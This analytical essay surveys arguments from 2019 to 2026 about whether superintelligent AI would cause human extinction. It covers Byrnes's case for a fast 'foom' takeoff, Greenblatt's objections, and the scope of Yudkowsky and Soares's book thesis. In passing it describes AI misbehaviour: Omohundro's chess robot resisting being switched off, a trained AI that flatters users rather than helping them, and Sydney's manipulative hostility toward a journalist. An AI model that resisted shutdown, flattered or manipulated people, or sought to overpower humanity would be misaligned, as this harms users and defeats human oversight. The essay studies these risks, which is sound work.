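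The drawback is that the sequence applies only to a particular kind of system. Suppose that researchers abandon human text and human raters, and train a network entirely in simulated worlds where a program computes the score. Cotra's 20 pleasing mistakes would disappear, but the cleaning robot's problem would remain. It would also remain if AI systems bred a new program by evolutionary search, without gradient descent, because the search keeps whatever scores well. It would disappear only if engineers could write the goal directly into the machine. They would then face the older problem of Yudkowsky's smiley faces, which is whether the goal they wrote is the one they meant.

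The papers of 2019 to 2022 concern the term $P(\text{extinction} \mid m)$ in the previous section's sum, for methods that train a system by its score. Cotra's paper covers one such method in detail. For a method that has nothing in common with these, the extinction argument has only the support it had in 2012. That support includes Bostrom's two theses, which show that a superintelligence could be dangerous but not that it would be.

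## 2023 to mid-2025: if language models fall short, does the danger remain?

By the spring of 2023, most public argument about AI was about language models. Some writers doubted that these models could become powerful agents, and rejected the extinction argument for that reason. Steven Byrnes shared the doubt but did not think it was any reason to reject the argument.

### A missing body and a distant date

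Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepted ordinary fears about AI, such as killer drones and misread X-rays, but thought ordinary engineering could deal with them. He called the special fear of superintelligence nonsense, because it depends on taking badly defined human traits like "general intelligence" and imagining a machine with more of them. He thought people move too easily from something they can count to something they can't. For example, they may think a program that looks 30 moves ahead at Go is on its way to superintelligence, though by that standard a printed bus timetable thinks 1,000 moves ahead.

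Rao argued that the special fear makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences, and if the machine's experience puts it in closer touch with reality than ours does. Rao accepted that a computer might have the experiences of a salamander, but he thought the AIs people were actually building had none and that more computing power wouldn't help. In Byrnes's summary, the essay ends by claiming that a language model trained on internet text won't become an agent that gets things done, but that an AI trained with a robot body could.

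A reader from the forum LessWrong asked in the comments whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build the AI with a body, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Rao answered that such an AI would be an ordinary engineering risk, no worse than sharks or a virus. He thought that extra computing power yields less and less extra ability to act in the world, and that humans may already be near the limit. This argument about danger doesn't depend on bodies or language models, because Rao is disputing the premise that any kind of ASI could defeat humanity. If he is wrong about that, the need for a body only delays the danger. His condition about experience is also hard to reconcile with Omohundro's chess robot, which avoids being switched off because of a calculation that doesn't involve experience.

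Sarah Constantin conceded much more in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023). She agreed that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, that it would kill us all by default, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denied only that scaling language models would bring this about soon. *Sarah Constantin: "Why I am Not An AI Doomer"*, a short LessWrong notice of the essay, gives her estimate as more than ten years until an AGI that acts as an agent. She doubted that the main lines of research would give an AI a good model of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in how it understands the world. One reader objected that anyone who thought alignment was that hard should be very worried even if AGI was a long way off.

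In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin later withdrew the essay as written. She now expected the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as ours sooner or later, largely because she realized she had misjudged it. She had assumed that researchers who departed from the prevailing approach would ruin their careers and that nobody would fund their work. She had also thought AI-trained robots made no business sense, but investors then put $675 million into one company making them and reportedly close to $300 million into another. She concluded that when so much money is on offer, anyone with a halfway credible alternative will get a chance to try it.

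Constantin still thought that a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology, because that takes experiments. She also still thought that no current model had the kind of agency that leads an animal to protect itself. So she changed her mind about AGI's arrival mostly because of the alternatives to language models. In 2023 she had agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default, but she now wrote that she didn't know what to expect from it and had never given the question much serious thought.

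### Six classes of design

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, used both essays as examples of a common mistake. He thought transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world, was obviously coming eventually. His reason was that computers will one day be able to run algorithms like the brain's, 100 times faster and in enormous numbers. He sorted the possible designs into six classes, from A, which leaves the least to invent, to F, which leaves the most.

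Class A is what people mean when they say that scale is all you need. In classes A to C, language models are enough. Classes D and E go beyond language models, and Byrnes put algorithms like the brain's, which uses networks of neurons but not "deep" ones in the engineer's sense, in E. He thought E the most likely, and suspected that he was the only full-time researcher on extinction risk who did. He gave negligible weight to F and low weight to A, B and C. He was less confident about C because it is broad enough to include many designs that nobody has thought of.

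Class A matches the scaling reading of "current paradigm", classes A to C roughly match the language-model reading, and classes A to D roughly match the deep-learning reading. Byrnes therefore expected transformative AI to fall outside all three. It would presumably still fit the grown-not-designed reading, since a brain-like learner would learn most of what it knows rather than have engineers code it in.

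An "LLM plateau-ist", in Byrnes's definition, expects A and B, and usually C, to stop improving before they become transformative. Some plateau-ists have a theory of what transformative AI needs to do and think language models aren't built to do it. Others extrapolate from what current models can do and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before those models become transformative. Byrnes was in the first group, but he declined to publish his reasons because, if they were right, they might help somebody build the AI he feared. Readers therefore couldn't check his forecast, but they could still assess his claim about what follows if language models do fall short, which made up most of the post.

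Byrnes's answer to whether a plateau would prove the worry wrong was "No no no, a million times no". He thought a plateau would be good evidence that transformative AI was not imminent, but not that AI from classes D to F would go well. He felt fairly safe about 2023 and probably 2024. If Rao was right that AI needs a body, Byrnes argued, people would obviously build AIs with bodies sooner or later, and Rao should have asked whether those would be dangerous. He also thought Constantin should have picked a different title.

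He also didn't think a plateau would guarantee several decades of safety. AI research in 2023 was very different from AI research 10 or 20 years earlier, so another 10 or 20 years could be enough for people to invent, develop and scale up a new technique. This was the strongest objection to Constantin's first essay, and she later changed her mind on a similar point.

Byrnes went further and said he would be slightly less concerned if he believed class A was enough. A commenter objected that nobody knows what an unknown algorithm will be like, so it might well be easy to control. Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with brain-like AI, or more broadly with AI that relies on reinforcement learning much more centrally than language models did, rather than with a complete unknown. He thought that more reinforcement learning generally makes a system less safe. His ranking therefore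 depends on his guess about which method comes next. Someone without such a guess can accept that a plateau isn't reassuring, but has no reason to think it increases the danger.

Byrnes also allowed that language models might plateau before becoming the most powerful kind of AI, yet still be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. He admitted in the comments that he hadn't really thought about this until the month before. He still expected it not to happen, but wasn't confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for it.

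### Three doubts under one name

Another commenter on the same post thought that "language models or not" was too crude a question. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and the commenter distinguished three claims:

1. The current transformer language model, made bigger, will never reach AGI.
2. A transformer trained to predict text will never reach AGI, but one trained on something else, or towards another objective, might.
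3. A language model that is a transformer will never reach AGI, but one with a different architecture or training process might.

Somebody who believes only the first claim should expect the remaining gap to close as soon as companies change how they train the same networks. Companies have since changed their training to make reasoning models, so the first claim could be true and still have little bearing on the systems of 2026. The third claim, if it is about architecture, implies that the gap is harder to close, because somebody has to invent a different kind of network. Even that may not take long. One person who replied believed roughly all three claims and still feared that AGI was close, because various people probably already knew most of what was needed to build it.

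In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to the top of the post saying that he stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Chess programs show no sign of levelling off, but they still aren't going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that no system can be transformative without those other abilities.

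This claim is more careful but harder to test. Rising scores count against a predicted plateau, but they are compatible with the new claim unless they are on the "other things", so the claim is only as testable as the list of those things. Byrnes had given one fairly definite example the year before, in *Foom & Doom 1*: an AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. If a language model did that, it would be hard to defend much of his view.

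### Very little computing power, very little research

In the 2025 post, Byrnes also said that he instead expected something close to "foom". The term is slang for a sudden leap from an unimpressive AI to a superintelligence within days, weeks or months, perhaps on hardware that would fit in a basement. Byrnes held this view knowing that most safety researchers now thought foom was somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already refuted.

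Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans, with that one design, invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that nobody has discovered it, and that language models don't have it.

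Byrnes argues that such a thing could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived many years earlier, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize. Nobody has claimed the prize, but that doesn't show that the proof must be long and complicated.

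Byrnes's scenario depends mostly on two numbers. The first is the computing power needed to train a human-level AI. He guesses that a single graphics chip of the kind sold for video games could train one from scratch, which would be a thousand times less computing power than companies were using to train language models in 2022. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

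The second is research effort, which he puts at 0 to 30 person-years. He counts from when the new method first does something impressive and clearly relevant to AGI, such as intellectual work that language models can't do, until superintelligence. This excludes the effort needed to invent the method, which could be huge.

Byrnes thinks this stretch is short because of how the two kinds of system learn. A language model easily gets human-level knowledge by imitating human text, but it is then unclear how to take it much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system wouldn't have that head start and would have to work things out for itself, as children did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language with no grammatical language around them. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not produce grammar. When a system learns for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games,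 most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and Byrnes expects whatever got it that far to take it further with little extra work. He thinks any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from being useful.

He puts this in terms of a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

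Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the AI better, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. A team of 15 people gets through 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 that also has a fast takeoff, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. To get through just one million in two years takes the equivalent of 500,000 full-time researchers, which is why forecasters who start from language models need AIs to do the research. Byrnes gets a fast takeoff from a small denominator, and so he doesn't need Good's machines that design better machines. He thinks they would only shorten a period that was already short. (He also doubts that language models will invent the new method, though he says he isn't sure it would matter if they did.)

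Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in no time if a single training run takes it all the way. His central expectation is that nobody will have put it to practical use before then. This matters for the premise that nobody corrects the error in time, because researchers might have only a few months when the system is both weak enough to be safe and similar enough to the dangerous version to be worth studying. He suggested that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away.

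### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that he had no particularly strong view that language models would scale to superintelligence, and that little of his position depended on it. He expected a slower takeoff, of between six months and a few years with some chance of a decade, and thought most of his reasons would also apply to a new method.

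Greenblatt argued that people will have a worse version of a powerful new method before they have the complete one. They may combine it with language models, so that it first appears as an improvement to existing systems and gradually becomes part of the existing trend. They will also run it on far more hardware than it ultimately needs. He expected that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

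He didn't think a simple core meant development would be quick either. One could explain much of how a modern language model works in 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to develop the models of 2025. The brain also seemed to him much more complex than a language model.

His other evidence came from board games. Programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill at chess and Go, and imitating human players got them quite far through it. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power improved an AlphaZero-style program by two to four standard deviations of human Go skill. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the middle and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. He estimated that crossing this gap of 5.5 would take 30 to 300 times the starting computing power, provided that engineers adapted the program properly at each stage. For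 AIs that match top humans at other work, he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held, crossing the same gap would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times the computing power.

How much delay this adds depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. If it needs one gaming chip, then 300 times as much is 300 chips, which a small company could rent, and a large company could get even 40,000. If it needs one of the world's largest data centres, nobody has 300 of those, and progress has to wait for better algorithms or more chips. So much of the disagreement about speed comes from disagreement about computing power, which is the part of his case that Byrnes did not defend.

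Byrnes answered that the weak early versions don't contradict him, because his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work done after the method does something language models can't. The work before that could take any amount of time. He also doubted that adding imitation would help. In his example, Alice says "huh?" when Bob says something she doesn't understand, and a module that made her repeat Bob's words would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, and that an AI could benefit from it more than they do because it can take in much more data.

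Byrnes then offered an imperfect analogy, comparing language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy supports a different story from the one about the basement. In that story, language models would first automate much of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of hardware.

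Another commenter argued that natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must be made of many separately useful parts and shouldn't be all or nothing. The best reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine gradually from cruder working machines, but a person who takes one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Neuroscientists and AI researchers are likewise copying a finished design, so they might get no useful intermediate versions even though evolution did.

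### What evidence would tell them apart

Greenblatt's view would gain support if adding a mechanism from the brain, or from another rival design, made language models moderately better. It would gain more if a system built on a new method spent a year or two as a mediocre but saleable product that needed a great deal of hardware. Byrnes's view would gain support if attempts to add such mechanisms kept failing, and language models kept failing at long projects without human help even as their test scores rose. The clearest sign in his favour would be a system that needed little hardware, was trained without human text, and went from toy problems to outdoing language models at real intellectual work within months.

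Most of the evidence for Byrnes's view would arrive very late. He expects the new method to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, so he predicts a long period in which every rival to language models looks unimpressive. Newport would predict the same, since he expects no such method any time soon.

On current evidence, Greenblatt's argument about speed seems stronger, since he can point to how chess, Go and language models developed, while Byrnes relies on an algorithm that nobody has seen. But the cortex is decent evidence that some other powerful learning algorithm exists, and Greenblatt didn't dispute that there could be one. A slower takeoff would give people more chances to notice and fix a misaligned system, but it wouldn't improve the system's goals. Byrnes also argues that even a takeoff with several stages would include at least one jump large enough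 for the newer AIs to overpower everything that came before.

### How much of the public case assumed language models

In 2023 Byrnes also criticised his own side, describing a "weird disconnect" among people who worked on extinction risk. When asked directly, many would give a probability of 50% or more that transformative AI would come from outside classes A to C, but everything else they said and did seemed to assume that it would come from within those classes, often from class A alone. His charitable explanation was that it made sense to talk most about danger from language models, because it would come sooner and researchers could do more about it. His uncharitable explanation was that people didn't really believe the probabilities they gave. He also advised those who were confident that AI would kill everyone, but only moderately confident that it would be a language model, to try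 harder to make that difference in confidence clear. He thought Yudkowsky was one of them.

By 2025 Byrnes estimated that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he complained that public advocacy was "way too centered on LLMs". He thought this let researchers working on more dangerous alternatives present themselves as allies. These are one person's impressions, and he said of the earlier one that he hadn't done a survey. Greenblatt, for one, denied that his own view depended on language models. But a reader of *Foom & Doom 1* commented that the conversation had focused so much on AGI descended from language models that they had stopped thinking about any other kind.

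If Byrnes is right about this, Rao and Constantin had some excuse. The older arguments covered any capable agent, but people who first encountered the subject in 2023 mostly heard about chatbots and scaling, so it was reasonable for them to reply to that.

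## September 2025: a thesis limited to "anything remotely like current techniques"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the extinction argument to many more people who knew AI mainly as chatbots. Its title covers any method of building ASI, but its thesis is narrower. In the passage that Kraus quotes as the thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an ASI "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

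The condition about techniques concerns how engineers make the system. The condition about understanding concerns what anybody knows about how such systems work. Both begin with "anything remotely like", which widens them by an amount that Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify. Since the thesis requires both conditions, an ASI could fall outside it by failing either one:

| | Understanding much like today's | Much better understanding |
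|---|---|---|
| Techniques much like today's | Inside the thesis | Outside |
| Techniques quite unlike today's | Outside, if taken literally | Outside |

Most of the dispute is about the bottom left box. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would belong there if researchers stumbled on it without learning why it worked, and so would a design that an AI invented and no human could understand. Taken literally, the thesis covers neither, but Yudkowsky and Soares's other writing makes it fairly clear that they don't think such systems are safer than the ones they warn about.

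Soares repeated both conditions in October 2025, when the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all (Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, 2025). He said that with our current understanding, "or lack of understanding", building such an AI "anytime soon" would be a death sentence. The time limit is sensible because "current techniques" will mean something different in 2045.

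Summaries of the thesis can easily omit its two conditions. One hostile reviewer treated the title as the thesis and summarised it as saying that if anyone builds AI, everyone will die, which leaves out both conditions and the word "superintelligence". A friendlier reviewer restored the conditions in brackets and added "probably" before "dies".

### What the reasons depend on

Yudkowsky and Soares's statements rule out the two narrowest readings of "current techniques". In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they write that their warning is about superintelligence and not language models in particular. They also call AI "a moving target", pointing out that people used to say a language model could only think in a single pass, and that researchers then got the models to produce long chains of reasoning and review them.

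The book's argument covers more than larger chatbots. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page on the companion website, describes several possible routes to superintelligence. Minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or researchers might need new ideas as important as the one behind AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the modern boom in 2012. Today's methods might also produce AIs just smart enough to build slightly smarter ones, and so on up to superintelligence. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* notes that a handful of people at Google developed the transformer, and that the next breakthrough of that size might or might not take AI past a critical threshold.

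It is harder to choose between the deep-learning reading and the grown-not-designed reading. Yudkowsky and Soares usually explain the danger in terms of gradient descent, but most of the explanation doesn't depend on it. They say engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it, like parents who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. In *Why does gradient descent matter?* they trace the book's detailed picture of disaster to how an AI gains a new ability when people demand one. They say no engineer chooses the solution, and a simple optimizer stumbles on a mostly working answer by tweaking a hundred billion numbers.

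An evolutionary search would also find answers that no engineer chose. So would an AI that tested thousands of designs for its successor and kept whichever scored best.

The claim about where an AI's goals come from is just as general. According to the book, training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and this would apply to any training that rewards success. In the chapter on why AIs end up with the wrong goals, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences would be extremely unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained", which is hard to reconcile with a thesis about gradient descent alone.

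Some of their evidence comes from outside deep learning. On the podcast, Soares granted that natural selection is not the same as gradient descent, but he treated human evolution as evidence because both are kinds of hill climbing, meaning that they accumulate small changes that improve a score. The book's reasons therefore best support the grown-not-designed reading, although nearly all its technical examples come from deep learning.

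In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don’t even understand intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradient descent doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. On this account, current techniques are dangerous because they let people make AI smarter without knowing how it works. Any new technique with the same property would be "remotely like" current ones in the respect that matters, so the condition about techniques adds little to the condition about understanding.

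New techniques do sometimes arrive without new understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of SwiGLU, a neural network component that researchers found by a kind of blind testing. The researchers wrote in their paper that they could not explain why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

### How much understanding would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could eventually learn enough about how intelligence works to develop methods the thesis doesn't cover. They compare AI today to alchemy, and in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* they argue that a chemistry of AI is possible. One of their reasons is that people already understand some superhuman AIs completely. Programmers wrote Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, by hand, so anyone with the code can see what each piece does and how it relates to the rest.

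Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a useful understanding of AI, not perfect prediction. People understand fire well enough to start it, control it and use it, even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log first. Similarly, a mechanic's model of a car's differential predicts how the gears turn while their teeth interlock, but not what happens once the teeth wear down. ChatGPT might never be understood even this well. The machinery behind one of its habits could occur in a thousand places in the network, and Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of study. They think a mature science of intelligence could solve the alignment problem, but they warn in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time* that insights that look simple afterwards can take decades to find.

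*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review, suggests that understanding of AI may not have to advance very far before it is no longer "remotely like" the present kind. The reviewer thinks AI safety is roughly where AI capabilities were between 2000 and 2010, with much more than half of the basic ideas already fairly well known but the evidence to confirm them still missing. The reviewer sees the problem as more like raising an army that won't stage a coup than like alchemy. Why soldiers might disobey is no great mystery, and tests give moderately promising evidence that they usually won't, but it is hard to verify that their training will hold in a situation unlike the tests.

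A commenter objected that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, since anyone who could make an AI obey the way a good army does would already have solved alignment. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the reviewer's main point that people may lack ways to check an AI rather than a whole science. If so, a few good instruments could make the second condition false. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that condition will stay true for decades, and the thesis will cover nearly anything people build in the meantime.

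### Missing steps

One reviewer expected the book to support a thesis about current techniques by explaining how modern systems work, how scaled-up versions of them could threaten everyone, and why present safety methods would fail. The reviewer instead found a very brief description of training, followed by an argument about any AI with strange preferences and enormous abilities. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that the book relies on vague theory and long parables and doesn't lay out its premises cleanly. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

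The reviewer proposed a thesis that would fit the contents better: if anyone ever makes an AI that is orders of magnitude better than humans in every domain, it will have seriously misaligned preferences and will kill everyone. The reviewer called this much weaker than the original. It is weaker only because it requires a much more capable AI, and its claim about methods is stronger because it covers every way of building one.

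The book gives some account of how present training could go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe gradient descent adjusting an AI according to its outward behaviour until it acts as a helpful assistant. In their account, this process also strengthens internal machinery that steers the AI towards, for example, cheerful responses from users. A much smarter AI with that machinery might invent interactions that it prefers to anything a cheerful user could provide.

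Soares explained part of this on the podcast. Suppose the people who rate an AI's answers give a thumbs-up whenever they are pleased, and none of them is prone to psychosis. An AI that wants to help and an AI that wants to flatter will then get nearly the same ratings, so the ratings can't determine which one the company gets. The difference appears later, when the AI talks to someone whom flattery can harm.

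This is a mechanism that applies to the systems companies train today, but it is only a sketch. It explains why an AI might have a drive that nobody intended, but not why that drive would be lethal once the AI was powerful. For that, the book relies on the general argument that an ASI would have other uses for the world's resources. Cotra's 2022 paper did more of what the reviewer wanted, since it followed one model through each stage of its training. The Sable story is mostly about how an ASI could win, and it doesn't fill the gap because, in Kraus's account, it starts when Sable finishes training.

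In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their arguments don't depend much on technical details. They argue that people keep making smarter computers without controlling them, and that if people make a very smart one they can't control, we die. This reasonably defends the wide claim, but it partly concedes the complaint, because if the reasons hold whatever the details are, the book hasn't shown that current techniques are especially deadly. Other reviewers dispute whether the behaviour of today's systems is evidence for the thesis at all.

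### No practice at running the world

Another reader of the book argued that current techniques can't produce the dangerous kind of ASI because the necessary training data doesn't exist. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and a chess program can make its own data by playing itself, because it is easy to check who won. But there is no enormous collection of strategies for achieving goals in the real world, labelled by how well they worked. Engineers could only generate one by running real experiments, which are slow and expensive, or by simulating the world, which requires the ability to predict consequences that they are trying to create.

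The reader therefore thought a chess program would never plan to hire someone to drug its opponent, however good it got at chess. Such plans aren't among the moves it trains on. An AI that wipes out humanity would need to find plans like that all the time.

The reader also tried to quantify the shortage, guessing that ChatGPT's training gave it about a quadrillion chances to test a prediction. If the equivalent for strategy is to run a company for three months and see how much money it makes, each trial gives one data point. A quadrillion is probably far too high, since developers train language models on trillions of words, but the experiment would be impractical even with far fewer trials. Ten trillion trials, with a million companies running at once, would take 2.5 million years.

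One commenter replied that the data does exist, because histories, novels and literary criticism are full of plans and discussions of why they succeeded or failed. People have also begun letting AIs act in the world and paying for the results, which produces new data.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more interesting reply in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws behind its motion. An AI trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better the more it understood about how planets move, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it were good at understanding that. Training an AI to predict people's writing can thus push it to become smarter than they are.

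*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists some more ordinary ways for an imitator to outperform the people it imitates. People tend to write about what they know, so a language model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. For the same reason, it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. It may sometimes combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

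These replies show that a language model trained on human text could in principle surpass human ability, but not that one would in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that modern language models look "not quite there yet". In a note, they mention studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics, a failure uncomfortably close to the Brahe example. In another note, they say that signs of AIs doing novel mathematical work appeared after they drafted the answer in early 2025.

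*Human, All Too Human* has a more careful version of the objection. To learn something no human can teach it, an AI has to explore and get feedback from reality on whether its attempts worked. This doesn't rule out current techniques, since AlphaZero, a neural network trained by gradient descent, did both. But the need for feedback does suggest that progress will be slower where feedback is slow, as in business or war.

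The reader's count is too pessimistic, though. Running a company for three months produces thousands of smaller results, such as whether a customer replied or an advertisement sold anything, and an AI could learn from each of them. More importantly, people become good strategists after a few projects, not trillions, because they apply what they learned elsewhere. The objection holds only if networks can't transfer skills from text and short tasks to long projects. Researchers can test this, and the lack of a dataset doesn't settle it.

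The reader also noticed that humans learn language from far less data than language models do, and inferred that the two must work in fundamentally different ways. Byrnes would agree, but if a more efficient way of learning exists, somebody may find it, and the shortage of data would not limit an AI that used it.

Even if the reader is right, the thesis would not be false, because it only concerns what happens if somebody builds an ASI with these techniques, and in that case nobody would build one that way. The reader more or less accepted this, granting that an objection to one architecture does little to relieve fears about others, but thought the book relies on the current paradigm to claim that the risk is imminent. Yudkowsky and Soares do think the risk could be imminent, but not because they are sure that no breakthrough is needed. They wrote in 2025 that obstacles might or might not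 remain, and that researchers would probably overcome any that did.

### What each reading is worth

It matters how wide the thesis is because a narrow version could be true and still account for only a small part of the danger. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this, and they assume that somebody does build an ASI. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it first comes from scaled language models, a 0.5 chance that it comes from some other kind of deep learning, and a 0.2 chance that it comes from anything else. Multiplying each figure by the chance that such an ASI would kill everyone gives its share of the total:

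| Source of the first ASI | Chance | Share if extinction risk is 0.9 for all | Share if it is 0.9 for scaled language models and 0.3 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Other deep learning | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

If every source is equally dangerous, a thesis about scaled language models accounts for 0.27 of the 0.90. A thesis about all deep learning accounts for 0.72, and only the widest thesis accounts for all of it. Someone who accepts the narrow thesis and has no opinion about other methods should put the total between 0.27 and 0.97, a range too wide to be very informative. Accepting the deep-learning thesis narrows the range to between 0.72 and 0.92.

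Scaled language models are equally deadly in both right-hand columns, but one total is nearly twice the other. So even proof that scaled language models would kill everyone wouldn't justify the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think the danger extends to other methods. Their reason is that the makers would understand what they had made just as poorly. If that ignorance is the main source of danger, a figure of about 0.9 for every method is reasonable. Byrnes would presumably put the figure for other methods even higher.

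A lower figure would make sense if some of the other methods gave developers more control over an AI's goals. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* mentions one candidate, LeCun's proposed design, which separates the part that determines the AI's goals from its model of the world. The reviewer thinks such a separation would make the goals easier to influence. If this works, an ASI could come from deep learning and still be less dangerous than the book predicts.

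### Too narrow or too wide

The scope clause could be too narrow to cover any ASI that actually gets built. Suppose the first ASI arrives after three more changes as big as the transformer. Its makers could accept the thesis and still say that it covered only the techniques of 2025, not theirs. They would have a motive to say this, but they might be right.

The understanding condition could also exclude some ways of building ASI from the thesis, and one critic already relies on it in good faith. The reviewer who compared AI safety to commanding an army agrees that the risks are unacceptably high if humans build ASI with no further enhancement, but expects something "modestly different", in which AIs that are almost superhuman substantially enhance the people who build it. Those people might understand far more than anyone did in 2025, so the thesis may not apply to ASI built this way. (Yudkowsky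 and Soares reject relying on AIs to solve alignment.)

Yudkowsky and Soares can close these gaps by interpreting "anything remotely like" loosely, but the clause can then become too broad. It has to cover methods that nobody has described, and critics can't check what it implies about them. For those methods, the thesis rests on the general argument from Omohundro and Bostrom and on the analogy with natural selection. These are enough to make an unknown method worrying, but not to conclude that everyone *will* die.

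The thesis might be better defined by the feature that worries its proponents. It could cover any ASI produced by a search for whatever scores well, if its makers can neither choose nor read the goals it ends up with. This definition would include a program bred by evolutionary search or a network designed by another AI, without anyone having to foresee the details, and would exclude a hand-coded system like Deep Blue. The makers of a new kind of AI would also know what they had to demonstrate to be exempt. But the argument might not be equally strong for every system with that feature. If the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone is right that training on human writing starts a network off near human values, the argument is weaker for a language model than for a system that learns only from its own experience.

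## Late 2025 to 2026: what today's systems can show about later ones

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their book with bad behaviour by real AIs, such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. The relevance of this example depends on how much an ASI would resemble a chatbot, and either answer is a problem for the book. If the resemblance is close, the mostly polite behaviour of later chatbots is also evidence, and it counts against the book's argument. If there is little resemblance, neither kind of behaviour is much evidence about ASI.

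Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (September 2025) and complained that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". She pointed out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare. She agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the techniques behind this improvement might not work on much more capable systems, but objected that they base a prediction on the faults of present systems without mentioning that developers have found ways to reduce those faults.

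Some defenders of the book discount present behaviour. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised a reviewer, who put the risk at 10% to 20%, for treating the "alignment" of current language models as meaningful and drawing too many conclusions from them. That position is reasonable, but someone who holds it can't also treat Sydney's behaviour as strong evidence about later systems.

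Collier also noted that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AIs by hand. The book now says that people grow AIs, and gives this as a reason to expect alien values. She asked why so much of the book covers how engineers make present systems if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Her objection is weaker than it sounds, because hand-written goals and trained ones can go wrong for different reasons.

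If an incident like Sydney's is evidence that AIs of the present kind will be deadly once they are superintelligent, a year without one is evidence that they will be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and that the chance of such an incident in a given year is 60% if the AIs will be deadly and 30% if they will be harmless. An incident then raises the probability of "deadly" from 50% to 67%, and a year without one lowers it from 50% to 36%. If today's systems had no bearing on ASI, the two chances would be equal and neither kind of year would change the probability.

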